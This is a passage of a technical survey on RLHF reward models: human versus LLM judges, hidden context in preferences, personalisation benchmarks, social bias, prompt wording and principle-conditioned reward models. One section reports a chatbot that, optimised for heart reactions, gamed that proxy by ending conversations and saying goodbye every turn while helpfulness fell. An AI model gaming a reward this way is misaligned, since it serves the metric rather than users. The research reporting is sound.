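The public model was only slightly better than guessing on coding. The study doesn't show whether the proprietary model's advantage comes from private data. People also voted on existing answers, not on answers from a policy trained with either model.

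LLM judges are an uncertain substitute for people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a small study, compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. Both people and LLM judges favoured the trained policy overall, but people called many more comparisons a tie. A majority of the four LLM judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. A majority of the human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. The annotators were not experts, and the reward did not come from a model trained on an open preference dataset.

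The largest test with real users relied on private data. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict when users would give a chatbot's answer a heart emoji, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Across ten versions of the chatbot that were not optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. The team then trained policies using this reward model and separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and tested each policy on at least a million live prompts. Giving the new reward model a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

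With the larger weight, the chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in every turn. Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so the reward model for hearts had learned to give farewells higher scores. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. Heart reactions are only a proxy for a good answer, so a policy can overoptimise them even though they come from people.

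## Reward models when people's preferences differ

Meta's reward model for heart reactions learned what users like on average, but an answer that does well on average can still suit many of them poorly. Some people prefer a short answer and others a full explanation. An ordinary reward model gives each answer to a prompt one score, so its scores can't match both groups' preferences.

### Two people and one score

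Suppose Ana and Ben ask the same question and compare the same two correct answers, one short and one long. Each follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Ana's scores are 2.2 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, so Ana chooses the short answer 90% of the time. Ben's scores are reversed.

If one person prefers short answers, another prefers long ones, and they label equally many pairs, the short answer wins half the comparisons. The training loss is then smallest when both answers have the same score, which wrongly predicts that each person is equally likely to choose either answer. Two people with no preference would have produced the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal which types of annotator a mixed group contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

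Now suppose 80% of the labels come from people like Ana. The short answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it about 1.05 higher. RLHF then pushes the policy towards short answers for everyone, including Ben.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

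This can be a bad result overall. In a hypothetical case where 80% of users gain 1 point of benefit from other content and 20% gain 10 points from reading about the grant, mentioning the grant is better by an average of 1.2 points per user. But a choice between two answers doesn't record how much the user benefits, so the other content wins 80% of comparisons and the reward model scores it about 1.39 higher.

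Nor does the reward model always side with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

This score is the average probability that people prefer answer $a$ to the answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$. Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. Most people prefer A to B, but B gets the higher score, only because the dataset includes C. A scores 60%, because 60% of people prefer it to each of the other answers. B scores 70%, the average of the 40% who prefer it to A and the 100% who prefer it to C.

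No set of scores can reproduce these choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the exact condition under which scores can reproduce a set of choices. It implies that the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Here B always beats C and A usually beats B, so A should always beat C, but it wins only 60% of the time.

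One remedy is to predict a range of scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Its predictions were uncertain where the two goals conflict. Judging uncertain answers cautiously made the model much less likely to prefer answers to harmful requests disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. *MiCRo* (2025) instead combines several Bradley-Terry models, one for each group of people, and weights them by context.

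Both methods still need some information about who is asking. Reward models can detect a few of the raters' traits from the text, as those trained on Community Alignment may have done with education, but a prompt that makes clear what the person wants is a more reliable source.

### Prompts that make the preference clear

*RMGAP*, published in May 2026, tests whether reward models use such prompts. It has 1,097 cases: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning and 222 in safety. For each case, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four answers and wrote a prompt for each, designed to make that answer the best choice.

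In one case, all four answers define armed robbery. The prompt for a terse, formal answer is a request for a precise definition for legal documents. The prompt for a chatty, detailed answer describes a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always scores the same answer highest will be right for only one of the four prompts.

With four candidates, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best of 24 models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time. These are some of the results, in per cent:

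| Model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (LLM judge) | 53.4 | 43.3 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 49.3 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 49.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 51.2 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 51.8 | 46.6 |
| Allen Institute, Tulu 3 8B | 42.7 | 38.3 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 25.0 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 25.2 |

The Skywork model and the much larger Qwen judge are practically tied for the highest accuracy, but the Skywork model's rankings are more stable when a prompt is reworded. Each prompt has two paraphrases, and the Skywork model ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings 58% of the time. The Qwen judge, which ranks all four answers at once, did so only 16% of the time. A policy trained with that judge would receive different rewards for the same behaviour depending on how a user phrased the request.

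Skywork's Llama version does slightly worse here than its Qwen3 version, although the Llama version did far better on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2. Checking whether an answer avoids a certain letter is evidently a different skill from recognising which style suits teenagers, even though both count as following instructions.

The scores may understate what the reward models can do. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and the "right" answer is the one for which a model wrote the prompt. Other models filtered the cases and people inspected 20% of them, but there is no human score, so we don't know how close to 100% a careful reader would get. The researchers also didn't train any policies with these reward models.

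### Guessing what a particular user wants

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them.

Human annotators rated both the chosen and the rejected answers highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But on a five-point scale for meeting the user's own criteria, the chosen answers averaged at least 4.8 and the rejected ones less than 1.5.

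No model exceeded 75.94% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, while Skywork's V2 Llama 8B scored between 66.6% and 71.9%. When Gemini also received the user's list of criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

Ma and colleagues describe the lower scores as a failure to infer and apply personal criteria, but in the main test the models saw neither the criteria nor any information about the user. The test therefore mostly measures how often a generally good answer happens to suit a particular user. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful, with average helpfulness marks of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers. A simple classifier that counts words such as "the" and "of" identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time, though unlike the reward models, it was trained on pairs from the benchmark.

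Giving the reward models a user's earlier questions is a fairer test of personalisation, but it reduced their accuracy. When another model first turned that history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. The reward models seem better at using stated preferences than at inferring them from a user's history.

The team also checked whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model works in practice. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small Qwen policy, and then to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older datasets of personal preferences, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.14.

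These numbers are far too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is unlikely to explain it. The results also depend heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests. Without it, the PPO correlation would be 0.9.

The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so some policies probably overoptimised their reward. On questions about the arts, the policy trained with InternLM2 20B met almost none of the users' criteria. Its score fell from 0.123 before training to 0.007 after.

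### Social judgements and benchmark scores

People also disagree about what is fair or offensive, and a reward model's training settles these questions for everyone who uses the resulting policy. Models trained on plain facts have shown a political lean, which suggests that neutral-looking data doesn't guarantee a neutral reward model. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models on social questions and compared the results with RewardBench scores, available for 24 of them.

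Three of the tests have labelled correct answers. They cover safe and unsafe replies, stories in which someone follows or breaks a social norm, and several kinds of ethical judgement. Another test, StereoSet, offers alternative continuations of a sentence. For example, after "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical continuation is that he came to the country illegally, and the other is that he is a legal citizen.

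The table shows rank correlations with RewardBench scores. The last column excludes 11 of the 24 models because they are policies trained with DPO or a similar method and scored through their implicit reward.

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 explicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the labelled tests | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
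| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Across all 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tend to do better on the labelled tests and favour racial stereotypes less, but they don't favour gender stereotypes less. The negative figure for gender could be chance (p = 0.07), and it disappears among the explicit reward models, which tend to prefer gender stereotypes whatever their RewardBench score. It therefore doesn't show that improving a reward model makes it more sexist.

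The link with racial stereotypes disappears when models are compared only within the same base-model family, so the choice of base model may matter more than what RewardBench measures.

An overall bias score can hide these differences. The earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 8B chose the stereotypical continuation in about 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the figure was about 64% for pairs about gender and 43% for pairs about race.

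Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. InternLM2 7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five models that the researchers studied closely, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. This fell to about 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text.

### When the question causes the low score

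That change suggests that the wording of a test can affect the score as much as the model does. Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined this further after INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter model with the highest RewardBench score in the study, scored below 50% on everyday morality.

The test had two flaws. About half of the pairs joined unrelated texts, because the long Reddit posts in the dataset have no natural counterpart. The prompt also asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, but the two "answers" were descriptions of actions, neither of which answers the question.

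The researchers kept only properly matched short cases and changed the prompt to request a description of a morally acceptable action. They made a similar change to a test that asks which of two situations is more pleasant. The table shows accuracy on the standard version of each test, in per cent:

| Reward model | Morality, old prompt | Morality, new prompt | Pleasantness, old prompt | Pleasantness, new prompt |
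|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 39.4 | 99.6 | 41.7 | 69.3 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 56.8 | 97.6 | 49.7 | 69.8 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 8B | 54.0 | 95.9 | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| InternLM2 7B | 89.3 | 97.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| Eurus 7B | 67.5 | 97.4 | 50.6 | 78.7 |

With the new prompt, INF-ORM's accuracy on the same pairs of actions rose from below chance to almost perfect. The model could already distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, but the old prompt did not make acceptability the basis for scoring. It may have scored the worse action higher under the old prompt because people are more likely to ask whether something is acceptable when it is doubtful.

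A low score is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement until someone has checked that the prompt makes the criterion clear. In GENIES, Clymer and colleagues drew a similar distinction between what a model knows and what its training brings out. Here, one new sentence in the prompt brought out the knowledge without any training.

Unstated criteria explain much of the gap in *Personalized RewardBench*, but not every low score. The five models stayed close to chance on the long Reddit posts with either prompt, so those cases are probably hard for them. Unstated criteria also can't explain most of the errors on IF-RewardBench, where the instructions already include their constraints, or on *RMGAP*, where the prompts are designed to make the preference clear.

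A low score on vague prompts also matters in practice if real users write such prompts. RLHF will then reward whatever responses the reward model rates highest by default, even if it would have rated them correctly given a clearer prompt.

### Giving the reward model a written principle

If stating the criterion helps so much, a developer could state it whenever the reward model is used. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work this way. It takes a principle, a prompt and a group of answers, reasons in writing, then scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them all. This makes it closer to an LLM judge than to an ordinary reward model. If Ana supplied a principle that favours brevity and Ben one that favours detail, the model could rank the same answers differently for each of them.

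The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. Four language models ranked answers by how well they followed each principle, and an algorithm looked for an order that at least three of the four supported. Two people then checked every benchmark ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. The model learned through reinforcement learning from about 4,000 training examples, which no human had checked.

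These are the pairwise accuracies on RABench and on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style:

| Model | RABench | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 69.5% |
| RewardAnything, Qwen3 8B | 81.9% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 67.3% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 8B without the training | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 63.0% | 52.6% |

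The new model scored more than ten points higher than its base model on principles that were not in its training data. A version trained and tested without principles scored only 67.4% on RABench, so the written principles account for much of the result. A model given ordinary supervised training on the same data scored 62.3%.

RABench favours some of the models in the table. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the four judges that helped label it, and RewardAnything was trained on labels from the same four. The answers come from ten language models of very different sizes, so FsfairX, an ordinary reward model, may have reached 71.4% by giving higher scores to answers from the more capable models.

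RewardAnything averaged 86.4% across all difficulty levels of RM-Bench when given a principle that put correctness above style and length. This is strong evidence that a clear instruction can overcome a preference for elaborate answers. Skywork's V2 Llama 8B, which was trained on far more data, scored 87% on the hard comparisons without a principle, so there are other ways to overcome it.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the principle is worded. On the hard comparisons, it was 82.5% when the principle was to judge only correctness, and much lower when the principle gave correctness and length equal weight. A principle of preferring accurate and detailed answers did worse than one of just preferring good responses. The best results came from principles with a rule for conflicts between two goals, for example that a short correct answer always beats a long wrong one.

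A developer can make such priorities explicit by splitting a principle into weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the short answer scores 1.0 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, and the long one scores 0.1 and 0.9. If Ana gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and detail 0.2, the short answer wins by 0.84 to 0.26. If Ben reverses the weights, the long one wins by 0.74 to 0.36. The survey warns that a policy can still exploit a badly written list of criteria.

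Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train a policy. They wrote one principle about refusing harmful requests gently and answering safe ones, and supplied 2,000 prompts but no preference pairs. The policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than before training and offered more constructive refusals to unsafe ones. GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of a policy trained with an older Skywork reward model, but people did not compare the two.

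The researchers leave open how sensitive the model is to small changes in a principle, whether someone could write a principle to manipulate the model, and how to predict everything a principle will encourage. People must also still decide whose preferences should count. In the college admissions example, the chatbot would mention the Pell Grant more often only if the principle's writer had thought of the students who need it.
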